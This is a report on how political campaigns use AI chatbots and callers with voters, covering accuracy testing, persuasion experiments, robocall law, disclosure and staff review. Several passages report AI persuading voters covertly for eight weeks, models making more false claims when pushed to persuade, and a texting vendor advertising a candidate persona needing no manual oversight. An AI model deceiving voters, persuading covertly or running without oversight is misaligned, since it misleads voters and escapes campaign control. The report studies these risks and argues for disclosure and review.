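The best experiment on a grounded election chatbot, *BallotBot*, measured how accurately and quickly voters answered questions, not how accurate the chatbot's own answers were. Ash, Galletta and Opocher randomly assigned California voters to use either a chatbot with access to the official guide to the state's November 2024 ballot measures or an ordinary digital version of the guide. On questions that required reading further into the guide, the chatbot's users were 18% more accurate and 10% faster. The chatbot made no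 difference to accuracy on basic questions, whose answers were at the start of the guide.

Grounding can therefore help people find a fact deep inside a long document. But the experiment measured voters' answers and did not report the chatbot's error rate. It also used a single statewide official guide, so the chatbot could not mix up counties. A more direct comparison may come from Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*, which describes a plan to compare the accuracy of VoteMate, a chatbot made for voters, with that of general models.

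Nobody appears to have documented a case in 2026 of a campaign's own system giving a voter wrong voting instructions. In the nearest known case, the AI phone caller Ashley gave false information in a test before the 2024 elections. The lack of cases is weak evidence that the systems are accurate, because reporters can question ChatGPT thousands of times but can't easily do the same with a campaign's texting system.

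### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google changed

All three companies worked with Democracy Works, a nonpartisan nonprofit that compiles voting information with state and local election officials and tracks changes to it. By 20 October, ChatGPT was showing the nonprofit's data on registration, deadlines and voting locations directly in its answers in the United States, with links to official sources, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). Google announced in September that it was adding polling places, registration deadlines and other official data to AI Mode, AI Overviews and the Gemini app (Richardson, *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, 2026).

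Anthropic first added a banner to Claude.ai that directs users who ask about registration, polling places or election dates to TurboVote, a Democracy Works site. The company also used more than 600 prompts about the midterms to measure how often Claude searched the web. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic's two models did so 92% and 95% of the time. Claude answered the remaining prompts without searching, though some may not have needed a search. By late October, Anthropic had also announced that it would include official state voting information directly in conversations.

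Schaul and Duncan found that the partnerships did not prevent significant errors. They tested voter guides, which are harder to get right than a deadline because a guide has to list every race and candidate for an address. They also noticed that warnings to check official sources often appeared below long, partly wrong answers. Jevin West of the University of Washington told them that such disclaimers have limited effect.

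A campaign shouldn't assume that its system has any of these protections. The companies added them to their own apps and search pages, and de la Fuente and colleagues point out that a model reached through an API doesn't necessarily come with the same instructions, filters or election safeguards. Answers sent by text message also come without a banner. The campaign or its vendor has to check that the AI company allows campaigns to use its model this way, then supply the link and the official data itself.

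### Free answers, grounded answers, fixed replies and links

Grounding is only one way to answer a voter's question. A campaign can choose a different method for each subject.

| Method | What the voter gets | How it goes wrong | What staff can check before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free answer | A reply the model writes from its training or a web search | The model invents a rule or repeats an unreliable site | A sample of replies |
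| Grounded answer | A reply the model writes from approved materials | The passage is old or about another county, or the model adds to it | Every document and a sample of replies |
| Fixed reply | A text that a person wrote and the system selects | The system selects the wrong text, or the text is old | Every text and a sample of selections |
| Link | The address of the official lookup tool | The voter doesn't open it, or the link is broken | Every link |

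A campaign's AI system should not compose its own answers to questions about voting. The 2026 tests show what would likely happen if it did, and the campaign gains nothing by allowing it because the correct answer is already on a government website.

The safest answer to "Where do I vote?" is a fixed reply with a link to the state's lookup tool. States United argues that this is the only responsible answer because no AI platform can match a voter's address with precinct maps in real time. The connections to official data that OpenAI and Google made later in the year weaken that claim about AI platforms, but a campaign without official data still can't do the matching. ChatGPT mentioned a state election site in 88.2% of its answers about polling places but in only 33.6% of its answers to other questions. A campaign can add the link to every reply about voting.

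A link also needs an explanation. When Google replaced its written summaries with lists, voters got an average of 9.6 links and no explanation of which to open first. One official link with a sentence about what the voter will find there is more useful. The reply should also give the election office's phone number for voters who can't open the link.

Fixed replies would also settle most of the conflict that arises over identification, where Carroll's rules require a system to give verified public information but no legal advice. The reply can repeat the state's official list of accepted documents and link to it. If a voter asks whether her expired licence is acceptable, the system passes the question to a person, because the answer may depend on her circumstances. When the researchers asked chatbots a question of this kind, whether an Ohio voter who had missed the deadline for changing her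 address could still vote, 7 of 12 answers were inaccurate or outdated.

A person can also write the fixed replies in Spanish, so Spanish-speaking voters don't depend on the model's translation. Literal translation led the chatbots to confuse polling places with county election offices. The links also need checking, since only 15% of the official sources that chatbots cited in Spanish answers led to a page in Spanish, according to Gardner.

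Grounded answers make more sense for questions about the candidate. Voters ask about hundreds of subjects in thousands of ways, and no staff could write an answer to each in advance. The campaign is also the best authority on its own positions, so it doesn't have to track changes by 50 states and thousands of local offices.

People who answer phones also make mistakes. Marion County, Indiana, began a project to use AI chats and a set of common questions partly to reduce inconsistent answers from its own election staff (Chatfield, 2026, *AI Voter Help Hub Final Report*). A campaign that replaces its AI system with hurried volunteers won't necessarily mislead fewer voters, so it should give the volunteers the same fixed replies.

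### Testing the system before launch

The invented statewide campaign holds 40,000 AI text conversations in its last 30 days. Suppose that 12% of them concern how to vote, slightly more than the one in ten assumed earlier, and that the system gives a wrong answer in 2% of those:

40,000 × 0.12 = 4,800 conversations about voting

4,800 × 0.02 = 96 misinformed voters

A 2% error rate would be far lower than the public chatbots' error rates in October. At IFPG's 13.9% rate, about 670 voters would get an outdated or inaccurate answer, and at its 5.9% rate for misleading answers, about 280 would get one that could make them lose their vote.

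A campaign can test before launch whether its system's error rate is likely to be low. Staff ask the system a set of questions and compare its replies with an answer key they have already prepared from official sources. If the system makes no errors in 300 questions, its true error rate is probably below 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three because the upper limit on the error rate is roughly three divided by the number of questions.

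If the system's true error rate is *p*, the chance of 300 correct answers in a row is (1 − *p*)^300. For a rate of 1%, that is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The chance is smaller at higher error rates, and at 2% it is only about 1 in 400. A campaign whose system answers all 300 questions correctly can therefore rule out error rates above 1% with 95% confidence.

An error rate below 1% could still mean up to 48 misinformed voters among the campaign's 4,800 conversations. To lower that limit to about five voters, the campaign would need 3,000 questions without an error. A single error in 300 questions raises the limit on the error rate to about 1.6%. Staff who find an error should correct the cause and then draw new questions, because rerunning the old ones would mostly show that they had fixed the faults they already knew about.

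The rule works only if the test questions resemble the ones voters will ask. Ten questions worded thirty ways each provide fewer than 300 separate tests. Real texts from voters in an earlier campaign are a better source of questions than staff members' imagination. Some tests should be whole conversations in which the voter changes the subject or insists on an answer.

A representative sample can miss a serious local error. Suppose the approved materials list the wrong polling places for a county with 0.5% of the state's voters, and a quarter of voting questions ask where to vote. Only about one question in 800 would reveal the mistake, and a random sample of 300 has a nearly 70% chance of including none of them. The mistake would hardly affect the statewide error rate, but it could mislead everyone in that county who asked where to vote.

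Testing in more than one language raises the same problem. If 30 of the 300 questions are in Spanish and the system answers them all correctly, the campaign knows only that the Spanish error rate is probably below 10%. It would need about 300 Spanish questions to make the same claim about Spanish as about English.

A second test should therefore cover the cases where errors are likely, however few voters they affect. Staff ask the system about every county in every language the campaign uses. They also set its clock to the day before and the day after each deadline, to see whether it stops telling people to register online after online registration closes.

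Campaigns should ask these questions more than once. De la Fuente and colleagues found that the same model sometimes gave correct information in one answer and got the same issue wrong in another. A system that answers a question correctly nine times in ten will usually pass a single test, and it will pass five in a row 59% of the time. Fixed replies need much less repeat testing because their wording never varies, though the system can still select the wrong one.

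The graders need a strict definition of an error. A true answer can still cause a voter to lose her vote, for example if it explains how to request a mail ballot but leaves out the deadline. Researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue used a separate grade for answers that were basically correct but could still lead to a rejected ballot or a missed deadline. A campaign should count those answers as failures. It should also count refusals separately, because otherwise a system that refused every question would get a perfect score.

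The result applies only to the version that staff tested. If the vendor switches to another model, or the campaign rewrites the instructions to make the system more persuasive, accuracy may fall and staff have to repeat the test. When the campaign adds documents, staff have to check at least the subjects those documents cover. Staff may not have time to ask 300 questions in the last days before the election, so the campaign should set a date after which it updates only facts that election officials have changed.

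## Setting limits on AI that persuades, calls or texts voters

An AI system can pass every accuracy test and still try to change how people vote. When a voter asks where the candidate stands on the county hospital, the system informs her if it states the position and stops, but it is trying to persuade her if it then brings up the opponent's record, asks what she thinks of it and answers her doubts. Carroll's column in Campaigns & Elections has rules for answering voters but none for persuading them. Under his rules, a system could argue with a voter for an hour as long as it used approved materials and kept a record.

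A campaign needs separate rules for AI that informs voters and AI that persuades them, because the two go wrong in different ways. Information fails voters when it is false or leaves out something they need, while persuasion can fail them even when every statement is true. David Rand, who worked on two large persuasion studies published in December 2025, warned that "arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission", according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, separates persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Any campaign can ban manipulation, but deciding how much persuasion to allow is harder.

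Instructing an AI to stick to facts may not stop it from persuading voters. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, an AI that had no instruction to persuade but could offer facts and counterarguments lowered belief by 11.6 points, about as much as one that was trying to persuade. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), however, models changed people's views when researchers told them to argue a side, while informational conversations had no detectable effect. The results probably differ because the facts in the conspiracy experiment all bore on one belief that the participant held. A campaign's approved materials are more like those facts, since staff wrote them to make the candidate look good.

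A better rule for informing voters is that the system answers the question, gives everyone the same answer and doesn't ask how they plan to vote. Staff can test this by asking each question twice, once as a supporter and once as someone leaning towards the opponent. If the second answer contains extra attacks, the system is persuading voters.

### What the experiments found

In a *Nature* study, Lin and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,000 Americans to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, according to Bailey and Torres (2025) in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. Brewminate reports that the pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters by a little over two points, and that the average shift was about ten points in repeat experiments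 before elections in Canada and Poland. The US shifts were probably smaller because Americans had already heard most of the arguments about Trump. All these shifts are on a 100-point scale, so 3.9 points doesn't mean that 3.9% of voters changed sides.

The other December study, in *Science*, was much larger and concerned policies instead of candidates. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The typical persuasive conversation moved them 9.4 points further than a control group. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and between 36% and 42% of the conversation's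 effect remained a month later.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders, whereas the experiments above compared it with silence or a written message. Its four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people in Britain, who were not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The AI moved opinion 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, 5.6 more than the winners of a persuasion tournament and 4.6 more than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. It also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points, although they earned £140 an hour and had a week to prepare.

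In the last of the four experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person, compared with 6.6 pence for talking to the canvassers. In a follow-up survey in September 2026, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation.

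All of those participants knew they had come to discuss an issue. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the open conversation moved it by 21.

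The covert chatbot had to wait for the topic to arise, so many users may have heard little of its case. The result therefore doesn't show that hiding an argument makes it weaker. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. However, a campaign can still invite a million people to have one.

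### Why accuracy fell as persuasion rose

In the *Science* experiments, the best way to make a model more persuasive was to have it make more factual-sounding claims. Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight sets of instructions, including storytelling and appeals to the participant's moral values. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence was 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Each extra checkable claim went with a gain of about 0.3 points. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would be most persuasive, and sent participants that one. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with one version of GPT-4o.

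The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more claims when told to use facts, but a smaller share of them were accurate. It made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, of which 78% were accurate. A voter would therefore hear nine or ten inaccurate claims instead of about two. The model probably ran short of well-supported claims and added weaker ones.

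The falsehoods don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A campaign that checks facts may therefore lose little persuasive power by removing false claims. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that telling a model to give only accurate information sharply reduced its ability to spread conspiracy theories. But that instruction ruled out most of what the model could say in support of them, and a candidate with a decent record should have more true material to use.

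A campaign that waits for voters to complain about false claims will miss most of them. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether participants felt the persuader had lied. Republican campaigns may need to check more closely, since Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the chatbots were less accurate when they argued for right-wing positions.

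By contrast, giving the model a participant's views, age, party and other personal details raised persuasion by only 0.43 points on average, and never by more than one point. A campaign can therefore keep the voter file out of its persuasive conversations and lose very little persuasive effect. Its choice of model matters more. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two experiments with 19,145 people that the models outperformed standard campaign ads, and that Anthropic's Claude was the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

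### Voters who can hang up

Researchers paid their participants (about £12 an hour in the 2026 study), but nobody pays voters to answer a text from a candidate they have never heard of. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Experiments mostly measure acceptance, but campaigns struggle to get people to receive their messages.

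However, participants in the *Science* experiments could leave after two exchanges and still collect the full fee, and they stayed for seven on average. The 2026 study found the AI more persuasive than human persuaders in 45 of the 49 subgroups it examined. But neither study could include people who would never sign up for one.

Most people who get a campaign's texts don't reply. In Wisconsin, roughly 1% of the people Defend Our Courts texted replied. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign that told CBS News that 1.7% of its targets replied. Vector Political told NPR that 5% to 10% of people reply to its texts, and that 10% to 20% of those who engage send or receive ten or more texts. Even at these higher rates, only between one in 200 and one in 50 of the people texted have a conversation about as long as those in the experiments.

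The invented statewide campaign, with its 40,000 conversations, would have 4,000 to 8,000 of that length. Suppose, generously, that a 3.9-point shift in ratings produces 3.9 extra votes per 100 conversations. The campaign would then gain about 160 to 310 votes, or fewer if most of the conversations were weeks before the election and the effect faded. Some people who chat at length already support the candidate, which would reduce the gain further. By comparison, if the same system itself answered questions about how to vote and got 2% of them wrong, it would misinform 96 voters.

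Texts are also a poor medium for the tactic that worked best, which was making many claims. The AI in the 2026 experiments averaged 294 words per reply. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to about 50 words and made it wait a minute and a half before answering, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Those debaters moved opinion by 9.7 points, so short messages can persuade, but the AI loses its advantage over a very good volunteer.

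Tadepalli argues that AI persuasion had no detectable effect on the midterms. Republicans paid for most of the AI-generated ads, but the polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. That is some evidence against powerful AI ads, though polls can be wrong for many other reasons. It is hardly evidence about AI chat, because so few campaigns used it, with so few voters, that even conversations as persuasive as those in the laboratory would not have noticeably changed the polls or a national result.

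### Texts and calls in 2026

Campaigns and groups that used AI texts had different aims. Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat who personally opposed AI, told CBS News that he wanted people to "feel seen and listened to" and that using it was probably the most complicated decision of his campaign. Defend Our Courts was trying to win votes. It held about 10,000 conversations in under three weeks, using a system that Convos had trained on Chris Taylor's voting history and positions, according to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*. Taylor won by a large margin, so the texts are unlikely to have decided the race.

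In most systems a person writes the first text and the AI takes over when somebody replies. Supervision of the AI's replies varies. Subtext advertises that the candidate persona it launched with aKillion needs no "manual oversight". That is an odd feature to want in a system that argues in the candidate's voice, though it may be convenient for answers about tax policy. Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, which runs texting for progressive groups, told NPR that people can lead chatbots to say "some pretty horrific things".

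No campaign appears to have publicly acknowledged using a conversational AI caller in the 2026 midterms. The best-documented example is still Ashley, the caller that Shamaine Daniels used in Pennsylvania. By December 2023, Ashley had made thousands of calls to likely primary voters, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Pa. congressional candidate became the first in the world to use...* (2023). One Republican operative told Axios that persuasive AI callers were coming, and federal law may be one reason they were slow to arrive.

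### The New Hampshire calls and the robocall ruling

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, Democrats received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them to save their votes for November. The consultant Steven Kramer had paid a magician $150 to make the recording. The caller ID falsely pointed to a prominent local Democrat. Kramer had previously worked for Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden, but the Phillips campaign denied knowing about the calls. Kramer described them as a warning about the dangers of AI.

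The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone calls, responded 18 days later, on 8 February 2024. It ruled that AI-generated voices are artificial under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice". The ruling took effect immediately and prevents callers from avoiding the restrictions by arguing that an AI system talks like a live person.

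Kramer's $6 million fine was for the false caller ID, so it did not depend on the ruling. After his acquittal, it was the main penalty he faced from the government, and he said he would not pay it. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million for failing to verify the number properly.

For a campaign, the restrictions depend on the type of phone and on who or what is speaking:

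| Contact | Consent under federal law |
|---|---|
| AI voice to a mobile phone | The voter must have agreed beforehand |
| AI voice to a home landline | Not needed for up to three political calls in 30 days, if the voter can opt out |
| AI-written text to a number on the campaign's list | Usually not needed |
| Volunteer who dials by hand | Not needed |

Consent to a political call can be spoken or written. A voter who gives the campaign her mobile number has generally agreed to calls on it until she objects, but she hasn't consented if the campaign only bought her number or found it in the voter file. The AI caller also has to say at the start who is responsible for the call and give a phone number. Voters can sue for $500 per unlawful call, or up to $1,500 if the caller knowingly broke the law. A campaign that used Ashley to call 2,000 mobile phones without consent would risk owing between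 $1 million and $3 million. Some states are stricter. Indiana, for example, generally requires consent or a live operator for automated calls, even political ones.

The FCC treats texts as calls, but the 2024 ruling doesn't cover texts from an AI because they contain no voice. The law also restricts texts from autodialers, but in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021) the Supreme Court limited that term to equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator. A campaign texting people from the voter file normally doesn't need one. An AI can therefore text a voter an argument without consent, even though it would need consent to make the same argument in a voice call to the same mobile phone.

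The ruling is also less secure than it was in 2024. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* that district courts don't have to follow the FCC's interpretation of the 1991 law. A judge could decide that a conversational AI is not an "artificial voice", though that would be hard to argue given the ordinary meaning of the words. A sensible campaign would get consent for every AI call, including calls to landlines, and have a lawyer check the rules again before the calling begins.

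### Telling voters that they are talking to AI

The 2024 ruling doesn't require an AI caller to disclose that it is an AI. The FCC proposed such a requirement later that year, but the proposal isn't binding unless the commission adopts it. According to NPR, campaigns in North Dakota and California have to tell people in the first message that they are talking to a virtual assistant, and a similar requirement was pending in New Jersey in July 2026.

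California's duty may be narrower than that. Its 2019 bot law, probably the one NPR meant, applies to someone who uses a bot online to influence a vote and intends to mislead the other person about its artificial identity. A lawyer could argue that a text message isn't "online", or that a campaign whose bot never claimed to be human didn't intend to mislead. California also requires automated calls to announce when a recorded message uses an AI-generated voice. Chatbot laws in Utah and Maine concern consumer transactions, so they probably don't cover a conversation about a candidate.

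In most states, disclosure is the campaign's choice. Convos encourages disclosure but doesn't require it, although Carroll told KSL in May that personalised outreach will work only if campaigns are open about using AI. He left that condition out of his July column. Some voters could take even "virtual assistant", the term used in the Wisconsin text that Wisconsin Public Radio printed, to mean a person working from home.

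Disclosing AI use doesn't seem to make a campaign's messages much less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their effect, and in *Just the Facts*, telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably reduce its effect either. Campaigns therefore lose their best excuse for not disclosing, but a label also won't protect voters from a misleading argument. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short warning beforehand can help, but a campaign has little incentive to send a good one.

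Disclosure gives the voter a chance to end the conversation. The first message should therefore identify the AI and its purpose: "I'm an AI system working for Jane Smith's campaign, and I'd like to win your vote. Reply STOP to end this." An AI caller should open with the same information. The system should repeat it when a conversation resumes after a few days, because someone else in the household may have picked up the phone. It should never deny being an AI, even if someone asks as a joke.

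### Three possible limits

A campaign could ban AI persuasion entirely. The system would answer questions about voting and the candidate's positions, and leave persuasion to people. The argument for a ban is that the campaign would lose a few hundred votes at most and wouldn't have to check thousands of improvised arguments. A ban is also the easiest limit to test with the paired questions from a supporter and an opponent. It would mainly hurt campaigns without volunteers. A candidate for county commissioner with three helpers can't replace 4,000 long AI conversations with human ones, and her better-funded opponent may not adopt the same limit.

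Another option is to let the AI persuade only when the voter starts the conversation. This respects the difference between voters who ask for the candidate's case and those who get it uninvited, and voters can end the conversation whenever they like. The campaign would need to define "starts", because if a reply to a mass text that ends "Got any questions?" counts, the limit excludes almost nothing that vendors sell. A stricter version would count only voters who text a number they found on a leaflet or website, or who ask for the argument outright, as in "Why should I vote for her?" The AI could then make the case on the subject the voter raised and stop there.

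The most permissive choice is open use with disclosure and fact checks. Its defenders can argue that campaigns exist to persuade, and that they already canvass and advertise without asking voters first. Voters can also question a chatbot, but not an ad. Hackenburg and colleagues add that cheap persuasion could help grassroots groups compete with richer rivals, and that some of the models they tested were more accurate than the human persuaders. But this choice requires the most work. Staff have to approve each factual claim the AI may use, with a source, and not just the documents it draws on. They also have to read a sample of whole conversations, because several true claims can together create a false impression.

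The middle course, with the strict definition, seems best for most campaigns. It keeps the conversations in which persuasion is most welcome, and there are few enough of them for staff to read a good share. Open use is defensible for a campaign that has people to check the claims. A campaign that bought the system because it has no staff should choose the ban.

Under any of these limits, the AI should not try to persuade a voter who has asked how, when or where to vote. Voters need that information whichever candidate they support, and adding a campaign message gives them a reason to distrust it. The fixed reply should end after the official link.

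## Handing questions to staff, keeping records and correcting errors

Some questions have no fixed reply. If a voter texts that a poll worker has just turned her away, a link won't settle the matter. In his Campaigns & Elections column, Carroll asks that the AI pass such questions to a person, that it keep records staff can review and that the campaign correct its mistakes, but he doesn't explain how. His co-founder Andrew Missey wrote in *AI Is Changing What Campaigns Should Expect From Voter Outreach* (2026) that organisations can now answer thousands of people at once "without requiring thousands of people behind the scenes". Campaigns hope to save staff time this way, but they will still need a few people to take the questions passed on by the AI, review its records and correct mistakes.

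### When the AI should stop

Carroll's phrase "sensitive or unexpected" is too vague for software or volunteers to apply. A campaign needs a list of triggers, with a person responsible for each.

| Trigger | Example | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Dispute over eligibility or identification | "They say I'm not on the list" | Staff who know the state's voting rules |
| Legal question | "Can I vote while on probation?" | The campaign's lawyer or the election office |
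| Threat | A threat against the candidate, a poll worker or the voter | Senior staff, who call the police if it is urgent |
| Distress | "I don't see the point of living" | A trained person, after the system sends a crisis line number |
| Position the candidate hasn't taken | "Will she vote to close the coal plant?" | Policy staff |
| Repeated confusion | The voter asks the same thing a third time | Any trained volunteer |
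| Request for a person | "Is anyone there?" | Any trained volunteer |

A keyword list won't catch all of these triggers. Carroll (2026), in *Campaign texting now routine; managing responses is not*, points out that voters ask campaigns to stop texting in many ways besides writing STOP. Missey told Campaigns & Elections that Convos recognises such requests from context, and a model can look for the other triggers in the same way. It will miss some real cases and raise some false alarms. For threats, distress and eligibility, the campaign should accept many false alarms to avoid missing a real case.

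The hand-off message should tell the voter that the AI has stopped answering, when a person will reply and where to get help sooner. It could read, "I'm an AI and I can't answer this reliably. Someone from the campaign will text you by 6 p.m. For an answer now, call the county election office." The promised time has to be based on the actual queue. The AI then stays out of the conversation until the staff member closes the case, so that the voter doesn't get two different answers.

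Staff don't need to be on duty most nights. The system's automatic reply gives the time they will be back, and the system calls the phone a senior staff member carries only for threats or people in distress. In the morning, staff should first answer anyone who reported a problem overnight. On election day, someone has to be on duty for as long as the polls are open, because a voter at a polling place can't wait until evening for an answer.

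### How many people it takes

Suppose the invented statewide campaign hands off 8% of its 40,000 conversations, and each one takes a person six minutes:

40,000 × 0.08 = 3,200 hand-offs in 30 days, or about 107 a day

107 × 6 minutes = about 640 minutes, or nearly 11 staff hours a day

The 8% and the six minutes are guesses, and the campaign should replace them with its own figures after the first week. Some cases will take much longer. Vector Political told NPR that some people talk to its agent for hours. A staff member who takes over a conversation has to read enough of it to know what the AI has already told the person.

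Two people who each spend six hours a day answering voters can handle 120 hand-offs a day, so they would normally keep up. If volume triples in the last week, to 4,000 conversations a day, 320 voters a day will need a person, which takes 32 staff hours. The two people would fall 200 voters further behind every day, and about 1,400 voters would still be waiting at the end of election day. The campaign would need six people to keep up. If the share of hand-offs also rose to 12%, because more voters had problems with registration or ballots, the work would take 48 hours a day.

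Daily totals also don't show sudden peaks. Mitchell reports that Subtext, which sells AI texting with aKillion, claims people read 95% of texts within three minutes. If the campaign texts 100,000 people at once and 5% reply, staff could be handed 400 of those 5,000 conversations in little more than an hour. One person can answer ten hand-offs an hour, which is enough for 125 conversations, or 2,500 outgoing texts at that reply rate. Missey's article gives a hypothetical example of 20,000 replies to 100,000 texts. At that rate, one person could support only 625 texts an hour.

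On 30 October, a campaign won't have time to train four more people to answer questions, so it should stop sending new texts whenever the wait for a staff member exceeds an hour, or 15 minutes on election day.

### Whether reviewers catch AI errors

An overloaded campaign might also have the AI draft answers to these voters for staff to approve, but research in other fields suggests that reviewers miss many errors. Campaigns already rely on this kind of approval. In 2024 the Biden campaign allowed AI-generated content in ads, social media and similar copy only after a staff member had reviewed it, according to Fortune (2024).

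The closest comparison is with doctors who approve AI-drafted replies to patients. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a study in which Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI drafts, four of which contained errors. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without edits, according to a summary by epocrates, and 13 to 15 of the 20 did not deal with the errors adequately. Yet 75% considered the drafts safe. The study was small, but its participants were professionals who could be expected to know the subject.

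In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. They caught 82% of typing errors and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required applying the task's rules, which were on the screen. A small bonus for the most accurate reviewers made no difference. People who were sceptical of AI did better than those who liked it. Reviewers flagged fewer errors when they had to supply the right figure themselves, but they also raised fewer false alarms.

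A wrong ballot deadline looks normal, so a reviewer has to know the rule or look it up to catch the error. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites evidence that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check. The review screen should therefore show the official date and its source next to the reply. Reviewers should also be able to flag a problem with one click and leave the rewriting to someone else.

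Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

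Other evidence is more encouraging. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. *For the record*, a review of speech recognition in healthcare, cites a finding that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Campaign volunteers may catch fewer errors, because a doctor who was in the room knows what the note should contain, while a volunteer may never have read the state's rules on provisional ballots. Even clinicians find omissions particularly hard to spot.

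Staff should therefore write their own answers to disputes and legal questions, starting from the fixed replies. This may not take much longer. In *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, Shryock reports that a Dartmouth study of 146,000 patient messages found that AI drafts often created more editing work than they saved. Managers should also make it easy for staff to pass on questions they can't answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people are less willing to admit ignorance after AI advice, even when the advice is wrong and accuracy is rewarded.

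### What to record and how to review it

For every reply, the log should contain enough for staff to reconstruct what happened:

- the time, the voter's message and the full reply
- the passages or fixed reply the system used, and which version of them
- the version of the model and of its instructions
- the person who approved the underlying text
- any hand-off, with the reason, the person who answered and the time of the answer

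After an error, the most useful log entry is the version of the passage or fixed reply, because staff can search for it and find everyone who received the same text. A campaign with several vendors needs one combined log. Carroll warns that when replies are spread across several vendors and phone numbers, a voter who opts out on one number may keep getting texts from another.

At two minutes each, one person can review 60 randomly chosen conversations in two hours a day. If a fault affects 5% of conversations, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one affected conversation. For a fault that affects 1%, the chance is only 45% on any one day but over 98% across a week. Staff should also read every complaint, along with extra conversations about voting that the AI did not hand off, to find any that it should have.

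Supervisors can measure how many errors reviewers miss by adding invented conversations with known errors to the review queue, where no voter will see them. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, they are finding about 60% of errors. If they also find six real errors, the sample probably contained about ten real ones.

### How long to keep the records

Federal campaign finance law doesn't appear to require campaigns to keep these conversations. The statute, in GovInfo's *Title 52*, requires a committee's treasurer to keep records of contributions and spending for three years after filing the related report. FEC regulations, reproduced by LegalFix, also require the receipts, bills and worksheets needed to verify the report. So the treasurer must keep the texting vendor's invoice, but apparently not the messages the vendor's system sent voters.

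Candidates for state and local office have to check the rules for their own races, though these may also cover only financial records. The D.C. Municipal Regulations' *Recordkeeping Procedures*, for example, list contracts and subcontracts among the records campaigns must preserve. Voters generally have four years to sue under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, so a campaign should keep proof of consent and opt-outs for at least that long. Once a campaign expects a lawsuit, it must also preserve relevant conversations.

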